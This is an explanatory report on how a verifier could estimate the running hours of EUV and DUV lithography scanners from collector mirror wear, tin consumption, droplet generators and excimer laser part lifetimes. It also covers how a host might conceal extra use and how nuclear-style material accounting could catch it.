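The best public hint is the remark in Bits&Chips that a collector now lasts well over a year. A source that fires half the time at 50 kHz would produce 788 Gp in exactly one year. The wear rate would then be 0.013 percent per Gp if the fab replaces the mirror after a 10 percent loss, or 0.063 percent per Gp if it waits for a 50 percent loss. Because these rates differ by a factor of five, a verifier would need ASML's own data for each model.

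### From lost reflectivity to pulses

With a known wear rate, the estimate is a single division:

$$\text{pulses fired (Gp)} = \frac{\text{fractional loss of reflectivity}}{\text{fractional loss per Gp}}$$

A mirror that has lost 10 percent of its reflectivity at 0.05 percent per billion pulses (Gp) has been through 200 Gp. At 50,000 pulses a second, that takes about 1,111 hours, or 46 days.

This means 46 days of continuous firing, but no scanner fires continuously. Fomenkov and colleagues give 60 percent as a typical duty cycle, the share of time the source fires. At that share, 200 Gp takes 77 days of running. If the machine is also available only 92 percent of the time, it takes 84 calendar days, even in a fab that never leaves it idle.

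The gap between firing time and calendar time used to be much larger. Feigl, Perske and colleagues (2013) report in *LPP collector mirrors* that the longest-lived collector on an early model, the NXE:3100, lasted about 11 months but received only about 120 Gp. At 50 kHz, that is about 28 days of firing, less than a tenth of the time the mirror was in the machine.

The published rates appear to be percentages of a new mirror's reflectivity, so the loss used in the formula must be too. A collector that falls from 41 percent reflectivity to 31 percent has lost 10 percentage points, or 24 percent of its original reflectivity. At 0.05 percent per Gp, the correct estimate is 488 Gp. A verifier who divided the 10 points by the rate would get 200 Gp and miss more than half of the pulses fired.

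The formula also assumes that reflectivity falls linearly. This is reasonable for small losses, since WikiChip Fuse describes the decline as roughly linear. If each gigapulse instead removed a fixed share of the remaining reflectivity, a 10 percent loss would mean 211 Gp, only slightly more than the 200 Gp from the linear formula. A 40 percent loss would mean 1,022 Gp rather than 800, so the verifier would want the maker's actual curve.

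Uncertainty about the wear rate matters more. If the verifier knows only that the rate is between 0.04 and 0.08 percent per Gp, a 10 percent loss could mean anything from 125 to 250 Gp. The published rates also don't show how much individual mirrors differ. Fomenkov's chart, for example, plots the average reflectivity of many collectors. If splashes cause most of the loss, individual mirrors could vary widely.

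As collector mirrors have come to wear more slowly, their wear has become a less precise measure of running time. An error of one percentage point in the measured loss corresponded to about 9 hours of firing at the 2016 wear rate and 111 hours at the 2021 rate. At 0.013 percent per Gp, it would correspond to more than 400 hours.

### What changes the wear rate

Between 2016 and 2019, ASML tripled the power of its source and the mirror's loss per pulse fell to a quarter, even though a stronger plasma should throw off more tin and wear out the mirror faster. Panici and Ruzic attribute the improvement partly to the extra hydrogen atoms that a brighter plasma produces. ASML was also changing the gas flow and pressure at the time, so its figures cannot isolate the effect of power. For a future 500 W source, Panici and Ruzic assume a loss of 0.08 percent per Gp, twice the latest figure they give.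 Applying a wear rate measured at one power to a source running at another would therefore be risky.

Wear fell fourfold per pulse over those years but about twelvefold per unit of light, because the energy in each pulse rose. At 50 kHz, an 80 W source delivers 1.6 millijoules (mJ) per pulse and a 250 W source delivers 5 mJ. A wafer needs a certain dose of light, however many pulses deliver it, so an agreement meant to limit chip production should take pulse energy into account too.

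The pulse rate affects the conversion of pulses into hours, and it may also affect wear. At a higher rate, hydrogen has less time to clear away the tin from one pulse before the next arrives. This will matter more if ASML's plans work out. Sources have gone from 250 W to 600 W, according to an abstract by TRUMPF's Jens Brunne in EUV Litho's *2026 EUVL and Source Workshop Abstracts* (2026), and ASML has announced a 1,000 W source that fires at 100 kHz. *Present and Future of EUV lithography* (van de Kerkhof, 2025) reports that ASML reached 1,000 W in 2025, and heise online's *EUV Lithography* forecasts that the technology will be in mass production by 2030.

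That EUV source could also make it unclear what counts as a pulse. It hits each droplet with three laser pulses, as Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech* explains, but each droplet emits only one useful burst of EUV light. A counter on the laser could therefore show 300,000 pulses a second when the mirror receives 100,000. Today's sources already use two laser pulses per droplet, so an agreement would need to specify pulses of EUV light rather than laser pulses.

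Cleaning the mirror inside the machine causes a different error, because it restores reflectivity without undoing any of the firing. The estimate then has to include what the cleaning recovered:

$$\text{pulses fired (Gp)} = \frac{\text{loss at removal} + \text{losses recovered by cleaning}}{\text{fractional loss per Gp}}$$

Suppose a mirror comes out of the machine with a 10 percent loss, but cleaning had earlier recovered 15 percent. The mirror has lost 25 percent in total, so at 0.05 percent per Gp, the source has fired 500 Gp. A verifier who didn't know about the cleaning would again estimate 200 Gp.

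Such cleaning is realistic. Fomenkov and colleagues expected cleaning inside the NXE:3350B to extend the life of its collectors. Panici and Ruzic describe a more ambitious method, tested at ASML's San Diego site on a deliberately dirtied collector. An antenna in the middle of the collector produced a hydrogen plasma, which removed at least 1 nm of tin a minute up to 9 cm away, but the system had too little power to cover the whole mirror. If customers' machines come to include a similar system, a host could run it during idle hours, so the verifier would need a log of every cleaning.

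How long a mirror lasts also depends on its design. Feigl and colleagues credit new protective top layers with very large gains in lifetime on the NXE:3100. Maas and colleagues describe a newer collector with higher reflectivity, which helped an NXE:3600D expose 185 wafers an hour in ASML's factory, against a specification of 160. Even at the same wear rate, a mirror that starts out more reflective can lose more reflectivity before it is too dim for the fab. The verifier would have to know which design was in the machine, as with the redesigned component in Neefs and colleagues' study.

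### Why counting replacements is weak evidence

A collector does not wear out at a fixed point. Panici and Ruzic write that fabs typically replaced older collectors after 100 billion pulses (100 Gp) or a 40 percent loss, and that the industry defines the end of a collector's life as a fall to 50 percent reflectivity. One forum member asked whether the 10 percent in Chen's post meant a new mirror every 46 days. That does not follow, because the 10 percent is only a point on the wear curve.

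A host can exploit this freedom by delaying replacement. A mirror that loses 0.05 percent per Gp lasts 200 Gp if the host replaces it after a 10 percent loss and 500 Gp if the host waits for a 25 percent loss. Waiting reduces the number of replacements for the same number of pulses by a factor of 2.5.

| | Declared | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Firing hours a year | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Pulses at 50 kHz | 360 Gp | 900 Gp |
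| Loss at which the host replaces the mirror | 10% | 25% |
| Pulses per mirror | 200 Gp | 500 Gp |
| Mirrors used per year | 1.8 | 1.8 |

In this example, the host fires its source two and a half times as long as declared but uses exactly as many mirrors as the verifier expects, so no statistical test on the number of replacements could detect the extra firing.

Replacing the mirror late reduces throughput. A commenter in the thread under Chen's post explained that the scanner can make up for a dim mirror by moving the wafer more slowly, so that each part of it still receives the full dose. If reflectivity falls in a straight line, the average loss over a mirror's life is half the final loss, which is 5 percent for the mirror replaced early and 12.5 percent for the one replaced late. The late one therefore delivers about 8 percent less light on average. With the source firing 60 percent of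 the time, the host produces roughly 5 percent fewer wafers per hour, a small loss compared with the 150 percent overrun it hides.

The long interval between replacements would not look suspicious either, because a fab that really does run its scanners lightly has spare time and good reason to put up with a dim mirror.

Counting replaced collectors can also lead to false accusations. If tin splashes ruin two nearly new collectors in one year, a verifier who assumes 200 Gp for each will overestimate the pulses fired by almost 400 Gp.

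### How long a swap takes

Fomenkov reports that replacing a collector stopped the NXE:3300B for 120 hours, the NXE:3350B for 50 and the NXE:3400B for 28. The target for the NXE:3400C was under eight hours. Its redesigned source has a door for removing the collector and no longer needs manual adjustment of the laser beam. Panici and Ruzic give up to 24 hours for much of the installed base and half that or less for the newer design.

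Faster swaps are harder for a verifier to identify. A five-day stop leaves a visible gap in a machine's output, but an eight-hour stop could be mistaken for many other repairs. The maker's work order would still show that the mirror was replaced, which a verifier could not tell from outside signs such as a drop in the fab's output.

Faster swaps may also lead honest fabs to change mirrors more often. Suppose the source could have fired $c$ gigapulses in the time that a swap takes, and the mirror loses a fraction $r$ of its reflectivity per gigapulse. If the fab replaces the mirror every $N$ gigapulses, its lost output per gigapulse is roughly

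$$\frac{c}{N} + \frac{rN}{2}$$

The first term is the downtime and the second is the light lost to a dirty mirror. The sum is smallest when

$$N = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{r}}$$

Cutting the swap from 28 hours to eight reduces $c$ by a factor of 3.5 and the best interval by a factor of about 1.9. A fab that cared only about output would then use nearly twice as many mirrors for the same number of pulses. In practice the effect is weaker because mirrors are expensive. But a verifier who expected the replacement interval of older machines could still mistake the effect of faster swaps for an overrun.

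### What a returned mirror adds

If the old mirror goes back to the maker, an inspector can measure its wear directly, and the host can no longer hide pulses by delaying its replacement. The measurement also shows how the wear is spread over the surface. Feigl and colleagues mapped the reflectivity of a collector at 3,360 points, using EUV light at the Berlin laboratory of PTB, Germany's national metrology institute.

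A map helps to separate steady wear from accidents. Suppose a returned mirror has lost 25 percent of its reflectivity overall. Taken alone, this points to 500 Gp at 0.05 percent per Gp. But the map might show that splashes have blacked out one-sixth of the surface while the rest has lost only 10 percent:

$$\tfrac{5}{6} \times 0.90 = 0.75$$

The even loss of 10 percent then indicates 200 Gp, and the splashes account for the remainder. In the same way, a host that blames a splash for heavy wear would have to return a mirror with bright areas between the dark ones. (The published wear rates probably include some damage from splashes, so the maker would have to work out a separate rate for even wear.)

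Comparing a mirror's tin deposits with the damage beneath them could help show whether it has been cleaned. Hydrogen can remove tin from the surface, but it cannot restore layers that ions have eroded or remove ions buried in the coating. A mirror with little tin but a lot of damage underneath might have been exposed to many more pulses than its reflectivity suggests. Nobody appears to have published a calibration of such damage against pulse counts, and the damage may be faint on newer mirrors if the hydrogen stops nearly all the fast ions.

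The serial number links the mirror to a particular machine, to the dates engineers installed and removed it, and to its coating history. Without the coating history, the verifier may assume the wrong starting reflectivity. Feigl and colleagues give an average reflectivity of 44.7 percent for one freshly coated collector and 39.8 percent for another after refurbishment. If a verifier assumed that the refurbished mirror had started at 44.7 percent, it would appear to have lost 11 percent of its reflectivity before its first pulse after refurbishment. At 0.05 percent per Gp, the verifier would overestimate the pulses fired by about 219 Gp, or 51 days of firing.

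Some of this information is available without removing the mirror. Fomenkov shows pictures of the EUV light beyond the collector's focus, in which the mirror's surface is visible. ASML could compare such pictures over time to see how fast a collector is wearing and when cleaning or a splash changed it. The last picture should also match the returned mirror. If it doesn't, the host may have cleaned the mirror or returned a different one, perhaps from an undeclared stock.

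### Who can refurbish a collector

Refurbishment can remove all this evidence, so the inspector has to see the mirror first. The mildest treatment removes the tin but keeps the coating. Scraping can damage the coating's layers, so researchers have tried gentler methods, such as blasting the surface with dry ice pellets or cooling the tin until it turns brittle and crumbles.

Feigl and colleagues report that if the top of the coating is also damaged, a specialist can restore just that part and recover about 90 percent of the original reflectivity. They report no loss of reflectivity when the whole coating is stripped off and replaced. In their example, the new coating had a reflectivity of 43.8 percent, compared with 39.8 percent for the old one. After such a replacement, neither the reflectivity nor the coating would show how many pulses the mirror had previously been exposed to.

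A collector mirror can be stripped and recoated several times. In *Collector development with IR suppression and EUVL optics refurbishment at RIT*, Platonov, Kriese and colleagues (2013) did this to test samples, which lost 1 to 2 percent of their reflectivity in each cycle. Samples with a protective layer under the coating lost only 1.2 percent after five cycles. Removing just the top layers with a beam of argon ions reduced reflectivity by 6 to 12 percent, because argon got into the layers below.

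In 2013 at least two companies were working on refurbishing collectors. Feigl's company, optiX fab in Jena, Germany, had already restored full-size ones. Platonov's, Rigaku Innovative Technologies in Michigan, was about to install a coating machine for mirrors up to 75 cm across. It is unclear which companies do this work for ASML today. Any of them could record each mirror's condition on arrival, but a host with access to a coating machine this large could refurbish its own mirrors and leave no record.

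Few laboratories could measure a collector. PTB in Berlin could map a full-size one, but the instrument Rigaku used at NIST, the US standards institute, only took mirrors up to 45 cm. China would have the most interest in this evidence and might not trust measurements made only in Germany or the United States. Sending a collector to a Chinese laboratory would conflict with the export ban on EUV parts, so it would probably be easier to let Chinese inspectors attend the measurement at PTB.

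## Can tin supply be checked against declared hours?

Tin consumption seems a simpler measure of running time than a collector's reflectivity. The generator releases droplets of nearly identical mass at a steady rate, so a verifier who knows the mass and the rate can convert kilograms of tin into hours. However, the result is how long the droplets flowed, not how long the laser fired at them. A host can also buy tin almost anywhere, so supply records may not cover all the tin used.

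### How much tin the stream uses

Inside the droplet generator, an inert gas pushes molten tin through a filter and out of a very fine nozzle. Vibrations break the jet into tiny droplets, which merge into larger ones on their way to the laser. In an example from Fomenkov and colleagues, about 100 of the tiny droplets go into each one that the laser hits. The mass of tin used per hour is

$$m = \frac{\pi}{6}\,d^3\,\rho\,f \times 3600$$

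where $d$ is the diameter of the merged droplet, $\rho$ is the density of liquid tin (about 7.0 grams per cubic centimeter) and $f$ is the number of droplets per second. At 50,000 droplets a second, this gives:

| Droplet diameter | Tin per hour | Tin per year of constant flow | Stream hours from 50 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 µm | 5.3 g | 46 kg | 9,470 |
| 27 µm | 13.0 g | 114 kg | 3,850 |
| 30 µm | 17.8 g | 156 kg | 2,810 |

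Fomenkov and colleagues gave 20 to 30 µm as the typical range of droplet diameters in 2017. Because mass grows with the cube of the diameter, a 30 µm droplet contains more than three times as much tin as a 20 µm one. If a verifier knew only that a machine had used 50 kg of tin, the stream could have flowed for anywhere from about four months to more than a year. Fomenkov gives 27 µm for ASML's sources in 2019, which narrows the range a lot, but an error of 1 µm would still change the estimated running time by about 11 percent.

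The droplet rate matters less than the formula suggests. Fomenkov shows photographs of droplets from a single 5.5 µm nozzle at a nearly constant pressure of about 1,000 pounds per square inch (psi). At 30,000 droplets a second they were 37 µm wide, at 50,000 they were 31 µm, and at 500,000 they were 14 µm. Put into the formula, these figures give 20, 20 and 18 grams an hour, which is the same flow within the rounding of the diameters. Faster vibration only cuts the same jet into smaller pieces. What sets the flow is the nozzle and the gas pressure:

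$$\text{tin per hour} \propto \text{nozzle area} \times \sqrt{\text{pressure}}$$

If the pressure quadruples, the same nozzle lets through about twice as much tin. ASML has been raising the pressure because a more powerful plasma disturbs the next droplet, and faster droplets can travel farther apart. It has probably also changed the nozzle, so a verifier could not use these photographs to work out a newer source's tin flow. Hummler and colleagues attribute part of the NXE:3800E's extra power to a better droplet generator, which is another reason to calibrate each model separately.

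Weighing tin would be a better calibration than measuring droplets. With the laser off, an inspector could let the stream run into an empty catcher for a day and weigh the tin collected. At 13 grams an hour, that would be about 312 grams, which an ordinary laboratory scale can measure to well under 1 percent. The inspector would have to repeat the test at each pressure setting the host uses, and again when a new type of generator arrives. ASML could also supply the figures, and the inspector could check them by weighing.

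### Where the tin goes

The most detailed public model of tin use is an early one. Richardson, Takenoshita and Schmid, in *Tin inventory for HVM EUVL sources*, compared several source designs at a time when nobody had yet chosen one for mass production. They divide the tin supplied to a source into three parts:

$$M_{\text{supplied}} = M_{\text{radiating}} + M_{\text{retrieved}} + M_{\text{wasted}}$$

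The radiating tin is the small amount that produces EUV light. Retrieved tin lands where the operator can collect it, and wasted tin spreads through the source chamber.

By one calculation, a source that fires a laser at droplets of pure tin is supplied with 210 kg of tin a year. Of this, 157 kg is retrieved, 52 kg is waste and less than half a kilogram radiates. The calculation assumes that the droplets are 52 µm wide and arrive 48,000 times a second, and that the laser hits every second one. It also assumes that half of each droplet the laser hits can be retrieved, along with all of each droplet it misses. Finally, it assumes that the source never breaks down and that tin flows only while a wafer is being exposed, which takes 9 seconds out of every 36.

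Today's sources differ from this in two ways that partly cancel out. A 27 µm droplet holds only about a seventh as much tin as a 52 µm one. With the smaller droplets, a rate of 50,000 a second and the same pattern of 9 seconds in 36, the yearly supply would fall from 210 kg to 28 kg. But a modern generator does not stop between wafers. If the stream flows all the time, the figure is four times higher, or 114 kg. (The original 52 µm droplets would have needed about 850 kg a year on the same basis.)

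Richardson and colleagues were promoting their own rival design, which would use droplets containing only a little tin and need about 6 kg of tin a year, so they had some reason to emphasize how much tin pure droplets use. Their division of the tin into three parts is more useful to a verifier than their totals, because it applies to droplets of any size.

### What tin can say about an idle machine

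Their model has a separate term for tin that flows while the scanner loads and unloads wafers. A stream left on while the machine waits for work also uses tin.

Suppose a host declares 2,000 firing hours in a year. If the source fires for 60 percent of the time the scanner runs, those hours require about 3,330 running hours and 43 kg of tin. If the verifier finds 114 kg instead, the host might have run the scanner all year, with 5,256 firing hours, or it might have told the truth and left the tin stream on while the scanner was idle.

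The second explanation is plausible for short pauses. In the TSMC patent *Refill and replacement method for droplet generator*, Tu, Chang and colleagues (2021) warn that the nozzle clogs more if the generator gets too cold. Cooling and reheating also take several hours.

Leaving the stream on is much less plausible for a pause of several months. Fomenkov reported in 2019 that a droplet generator ran for a little over 700 hours on average. In the example above, leaving the stream on for the 5,430 idle hours would use up nearly eight generators. A host that did this should have the parts records to prove it, and the verifier could reasonably ask why it left the stream on.

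An agreement could avoid much of this argument by setting a rule for long pauses. For example, a host that wanted credit for more than a week of idling might have to stop the stream, let the generator cool and allow an inspector to seal it in place. The source cannot fire while the seal is intact. These stops would cause some extra clogging and perhaps use up an extra generator now and then, so the verifier would have to allow for this when counting parts.

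### Droplet generators and the end of refill stops

Replacement generators are a second measure of stream hours, and they are harder to hide than tin because they come from the maker. If each generator lasts 700 hours on average, 4,000 stream hours would take about six and 8,000 would take about eleven, though some generators will fail much sooner.

ASML does not appear to have published an average life for its current droplet generators. *Laser produced plasma EUV sources for N5 HVM and beyond* (Mayer, Brandt and colleagues, 2021) reports better performance and availability with an automated tin supply on the NXE:3400C, but its abstract gives no lifetime. A verifier who relies on an old figure could fail to notice that a machine has run longer than declared. If generators now last 2,000 hours, a machine whose tin stream has flowed for 8,000 hours needs only four. A verifier who still assumed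 700 hours would infer from those four that the stream had flowed for only 2,800 hours.

An outsider could once have estimated a machine's stream hours by counting its stops for tin refills, without weighing any tin. Tu and colleagues give "on a weekly basis" as an example of how often the generator is maintained. Staff release the gas pressure, let the generator cool to room temperature, open it, insert a bar of solid tin, close it and heat it up again. A week of continuous flow at 13 grams an hour uses about 2.2 kg. If each bar holds that much, a machine whose stream never stops needs about 52 refills a year, each with several hours of downtime, while a machine with half the stream hours needs about 26.

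The stops to refill tin have now largely gone. WikiChip Fuse reported in 2019 that ASML's new system could take on tin without being powered down. *System and method for supplying target material in an EUV light source* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2022), another TSMC patent, shows how such a system can work. One tank of molten tin feeds the generator at high pressure, at times at least 4,000 psi, while a second tank takes on fresh tin, so the stream can keep flowing.

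Continuous refilling removes a useful sign of how long the tin stream has run, but it also sends all of a machine's tin through one supply system. If that system weighs the tin or tracks the level in its tanks, it produces a running record of consumption. The host would control this record, as it controls the machine's pulse log, unless the maker received a copy.

Both patents suggest that a chipmaker could handle tin without the maker's help. Tu and colleagues describe robot arms that open the generator and insert the bar, but add that technicians or engineers could do this by hand with insulated tools. They also report the temperatures at which tin solidifies in the generator and include experimental results, so TSMC evidently has practical experience with the equipment. A patent does not show what a company does in its fabs, but a verifier should not count on ASML's service files to record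 every refill.

### Borrowing from nuclear accounting

Nuclear inspectors have long had to account for materials that come as powders and liquids, some of which stick to pipes or leave with the waste. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for*, a glossary entry, defines this quantity as the difference between the inventory in the books and the inventory physically present:

$$\text{MUF} = (PB + X - Y) - PE$$

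$PB$ is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, $X$ is what came in, $Y$ is what went out and $PE$ is the physical inventory at the end. If the inventory consists of separate items, the result should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. For bulk material, a small difference is normal because no measurement is perfect.

A scanner uses both kinds of material. Droplet generators are items with serial numbers, so the verifier should be able to account for every one. Tin is a bulk material, and its balance takes two steps:

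$$\text{tin ejected} = \text{opening stock} + \text{deliveries} - \text{closing stock}$$

$$\text{tin unaccounted for} = \text{tin ejected} - \text{tin recovered from the catcher and vessel}$$

The stocks must include tin inside the generators and supply tanks, and the verifier should subtract any tin that leaves the fab unused or goes out inside an old generator. Here is an example with invented figures:

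| | Tin |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 20 kg |
| Deliveries | 110 kg |
| Closing stock | 26 kg |
| **Ejected** | **104 kg** |
| Recovered from the catcher | 70 kg |
| Recovered from the vessel | 20 kg |
| **Unaccounted for** | **14 kg** |

Dividing the total tin ejected by the hourly rate gives the number of hours the tin stream ran. At 13 grams an hour, 104 kg means 8,000 hours. A verifier who subtracted the recovered tin first would be left with 14 kg and underestimate the running time at about 1,080 hours.

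Some tin always leaves through the pumps as stannane gas, and some stays on the walls. Once the verifier knows how large these losses normally are, an unusual amount of tin unaccounted for suggests that an entry in the records is wrong. Inspectors at a nuclear plant worry mainly about a positive figure, because the missing material could be diverted to a weapon. With tin, a negative figure would be more suspicious, because it means that inspectors found more tin than the records show was ejected. If a host's records show 44 kg ejected but inspectors find 90 kg in the catcher and vessel, at least 46 kg came from a source other than the recorded ejections.

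Checking tin also requires much less accuracy than checking plutonium in a nuclear plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. In a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a measurement error of 1 percent is 80 kg, enough for roughly ten bombs. For a scanner that should have used 52 kg of tin, an error of 10 percent is about 5 kg, or 400 stream hours. An error of that size would be tolerable if the aim is to find a host that ran its machine twice as long as it declared.

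### Telling firing from idling by weighing the catcher

The balance may even offer a way around the problem of the idle stream. A droplet that the laser misses lands in the catcher whole. A droplet that it hits turns mostly into vapor, ions and fragments, many of which end up on the walls or in the exhaust. The more the source fires, the smaller the share of the tin that reaches the catcher. If a fraction $r$ of each hit droplet still gets there, then

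$$\frac{\text{firing hours}}{\text{stream hours}} = \frac{1 - \text{catcher tin}/\text{ejected tin}}{1 - r}$$

In the example above, the catcher received 70 kg of the 104 kg of tin. If nothing from a hit droplet reaches the catcher, the source fired for 33 percent of the stream hours, or about 2,600 hours. If half of each hit droplet reaches it, the source fired for 65 percent, or about 5,200 hours.

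The fraction $r$ therefore matters a great deal. Richardson and colleagues assume that half of each hit droplet is retrievable, but they don't say that this half lands in the catcher. They also wrote before ASML began flattening droplets with a pre-pulse. ASML could measure $r$ by firing a known number of pulses and weighing the catcher before and after, though $r$ would probably change with the laser's settings. No published test of this method seems to exist, so its accuracy is unknown.

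A host could also add clean tin to the catcher to make the source appear to have fired less than it did. Hiding 3,000 firing hours would require adding 39 kg of tin, assuming nothing from hit droplets reaches the catcher. Nuclear inspectors deal with this kind of problem by backing up their material accounts with seals and cameras. A verifier could similarly seal the container under the catcher so that nobody can open it between inspections.

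This check works only if someone weighs the tin at each machine. Many fabs probably keep one store of tin for all their scanners. Measuring tin use for the whole store would give the total stream hours for all the machines, but idle time on one machine could hide extra hours on another.

### Could a host supply its own tin?

Deliveries are the weakest figure in the balance. If their streams never stopped, the 314 EUV machines that ASML counted in 2026 would each use 114 kg of tin a year, or about 36 tonnes in total. The world produces more than 350,000 tonnes of refined tin a year, much of it for solder, so nobody would notice a change in EUV demand from the overall market. A host that wanted 4,000 extra stream hours on one scanner would need 52 kg, or about seven liters of solid metal. Tin also keeps for years, so the host could have bought it long before monitoring began.

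EUV sources use very pure tin, which somewhat narrows the choice of suppliers. According to Indium Corporation's *High Purity Tin for EUV Lithography*, standard tin is 99.99 percent pure, and the American company refines it to 99.999 and 99.9999 percent for EUV sources. Other specialist refiners also sell very pure tin. ASML does not appear to publish a list of approved suppliers, but a verifier could ask for one and collect sales records from those companies. This would catch a host that bought its extra tin from them.

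A host may not need tin this pure. Chen and colleagues start with ingots that are at least 99 or 99.9 percent pure, which is below even the standard grade, and clean the metal after melting it. Their main concern is tin oxide, which forms when air or moisture reaches the metal and can damage the nozzle. A centrifuge spins the liquid tin so that the oxide moves to the outside and clean tin leaves near the center.

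A centrifuge like this removes particles but would do little about dissolved metals such as lead and antimony, which Chen and colleagues mention as possible traces in the ingots. These metals might cause trouble elsewhere. For instance, lead forms a stable gas with hydrogen less readily than tin does, so the hydrogen that cleans the collector might leave lead behind. A host could remove dissolved metals by zone refining, an old technique in which a heater moves slowly along a bar of metal and the molten zone carries many of the impurities to one end. A country with a semiconductor industry could certainly refine a few hundred kilograms a year this way.

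The more practical obstacle is the risk to the machine. If homemade tin clogs nozzles, the host will need more droplet generators, which come from ASML. A host that makes its own tin to keep its tin use out of the records could therefore add records of a more conspicuous part. It would probably test its tin on one scanner first and might lose several generators before getting the process right.

In the model of Richardson and colleagues, three-quarters of the supplied tin is retrievable, so a fab that cleaned and reused all the retrievable tin could quadruple its stream hours without buying more. They point out that tin is generally cheap enough to make recycling unnecessary, so an honest fab has little reason to set up such a system. A verifier should therefore ask where the used tin goes. A fab that runs its scanners heavily but sends almost no tin to a scrap dealer or refiner may be feeding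 it back into the machines.

Low recorded tin deliveries prove little on their own, because a host could easily obtain tin elsewhere or reuse it. They are much stronger evidence if the number of droplet generators is also low and inspectors have controlled the used tin. High recorded deliveries are harder for a host to explain away, because a fab is unlikely to invent purchases that incriminate it.

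### What the 1,000 W source would change

Checking tin supply against declared hours will require new calibrations for ASML's planned 1,000 W source, which will use 100,000 droplets a second. Reports differ on the rate in current machines. Heise online gives 50,000 droplets a second, while *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) gives 60,000. The higher number may refer to ASML's strongest existing source, which produces 600 W. If so, a verifier who assumed 50,000 for that source would overestimate the running time for a given number of droplets by 20 percent.

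Tin consumption depends on droplet size as well as droplet rate, so doubling the rate does not necessarily double consumption. If the droplets stay at 27 µm, consumption rises from 13 to 26 grams an hour. If they shrink to about 21 µm, it stays at 13 grams. ASML has not said how large the new droplets are, so the true figure could also lie outside this range.

Tin use per wafer would also change. ASML expects the new source to expose 330 wafers an hour, about 50% more than the NXE:3800E. Compared with a source at 50,000 droplets a second, tin use per wafer would rise by a third if the droplets stay the same size, and fall by a third if the total tin flow stays the same. Under an agreement that used tin to estimate chip production, assuming the wrong case would make the estimate wrong by a factor of two.

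An ASML spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the faster droplet generator was still in development and years from sale, so none of this is urgent. Verification may become harder after the generator goes on sale, if customers can fit the new source to old scanners. ASML could not tell heise online whether such upgrades would be possible. If they are, two scanners of the same model could use different amounts of tin per hour, and a verifier would need ASML's upgrade records to know which rate applied to each machine and from what date.

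## Which other parts of EUV and DUV machines wear out with use?

Chinese fabs have no EUV scanners, so a verifier would have to look at DUV parts there instead. *Financial performance*, a chapter of ASML's 2025 annual report, reports sales of 279 DUV and 48 EUV systems for the year and stronger-than-expected DUV business in China. One advantage of DUV scanners for a verifier is that the makers of their lasers publish how many pulses the main parts last.

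### Why the parts of a DUV laser wear out

The gas laser in a DUV scanner is an excimer laser. Most of these lasers come from Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2013. Cymer's *Form 10-K*, its annual filing for 2012, explains that the laser's discharge chamber holds fluorine mixed with argon (for 193 nm light) or krypton (for 248 nm). A short electrical discharge makes the atoms pair up for a few nanoseconds. When the pairs separate, they give off a pulse of ultraviolet light. Cymer's fastest lasers at the time fired 6,000 pulses a second.

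The discharge runs between two long metal electrodes. Each pulse erodes them slightly, and the fluorine also corrodes them. As they wear down, the laser needs a higher voltage to produce the same energy, and eventually its pulses become too uneven for printing.

The laser's optics age because 193 nm light slowly damages their coatings and the crystal underneath. One set of optics, the line-narrowing module, uses prisms and a grating to select a very narrow band of wavelengths so that the scanner's lens doesn't blur the image.

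Both kinds of damage build up pulse by pulse, so manufacturers state lifetimes in billions of pulses (Gp). The Japanese company Gigaphoton was Cymer's only DUV competitor in 2012. Its *ArF Light Source targets immersion lithography tools* (2006) lists replacement intervals for a laser in which an oscillator chamber makes the initial beam and an amplifier chamber strengthens it. Two mirrors last 12 Gp each, the oscillator chamber 20 Gp and the amplifier chamber 30 Gp.

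Because these intervals differ, a verifier can check the replacement counts for different parts against one another. After 60 Gp, the laser should have used five pairs of mirrors, three oscillator chambers and two amplifier chambers. If a host hid a delivery of chambers but not of mirrors, the counts would not match. This works less well with Cymer's lasers, because Cymer's engineers try to replace several parts in a single planned stop.

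Lifetimes have risen a lot since 2006. Cymer (2017) announced a new chamber that extended the interval between services from 30 to 40 billion pulses. *Next-generation ArF laser technologies for multiple-patterning immersion lithography supporting leading edge processes* (2018) reports longer lifetimes for Gigaphoton's GT65A.

| Year | Manufacturer | Part or interval | Life | Firing hours at 6,000 pulses a second |
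|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Gigaphoton | Oscillator chamber | 20 Gp | 926 |
| 2006 | Gigaphoton | Amplifier chamber | 30 Gp | 1,389 |
| 2017 | Cymer | Service interval with the new chamber | 40 Gp | 1,852 |
| 2018 | Gigaphoton | Chamber | 70 Gp | 3,241 |
| 2018 | Gigaphoton | Line-narrowing module | 110 Gp | 5,093 |

Gigaphoton has since extended the replacement interval of its consumable parts by another 20 percent, according to *Contributing to sustainability delivers maximizing availability by the latest light source* (2023).

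### From pulses to months

Cymer's 2017 announcement also says that 30 Gp meant a service every seven to eight months in busy fabs. This makes it possible to work out how much of the time the laser was firing. At 6,000 pulses a second,

$$\frac{30 \times 10^9}{6{,}000 \times 3{,}600} \approx 1{,}389 \text{ firing hours}$$

Seven to eight months is about 5,100 to 5,800 hours, so the laser fired for roughly a quarter of the time. At that duty cycle, it fires about 47 billion pulses (Gp) a year. Cymer (2020) says busy fabs can run a newer model for about a year between scheduled services, which would suggest a chamber life of around 47 Gp if those fabs use their lasers equally heavily.

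Suppose a host declares 1,000 firing hours a year for each scanner but fires each laser for 2,190 hours, a quarter of the year. With 40 Gp chambers, each laser would need a service every 22 months at the declared use, but every ten months at the actual use. Across 20 scanners, the verifier would expect about 11 services a year and find about 24.

The verifier would again need to know each machine's pulse rate. Some of the lasers Cymer sold in 2012 ran at up to 4,000 pulses a second, and at that rate 30 Gp lasted 2,083 hours. Gigaphoton's *Evolutionary Immersion Lithography Lightsource Driving Lithography Performance* describes a model that runs at up to 6,750 pulses a second, which shortens this to 1,235 hours. A laser that fires more slowly takes longer to use up its parts.

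Pulse energy varies too. Gigaphoton's *Next-Generation ArF Excimer Laser, Model GT63A* lists settings of 10 and 15 millijoules per pulse. A host that moved to the higher setting would get 50 percent more light from the same number of pulses. But making advanced chips without EUV takes repeated exposures, which wear out more laser parts per chip.

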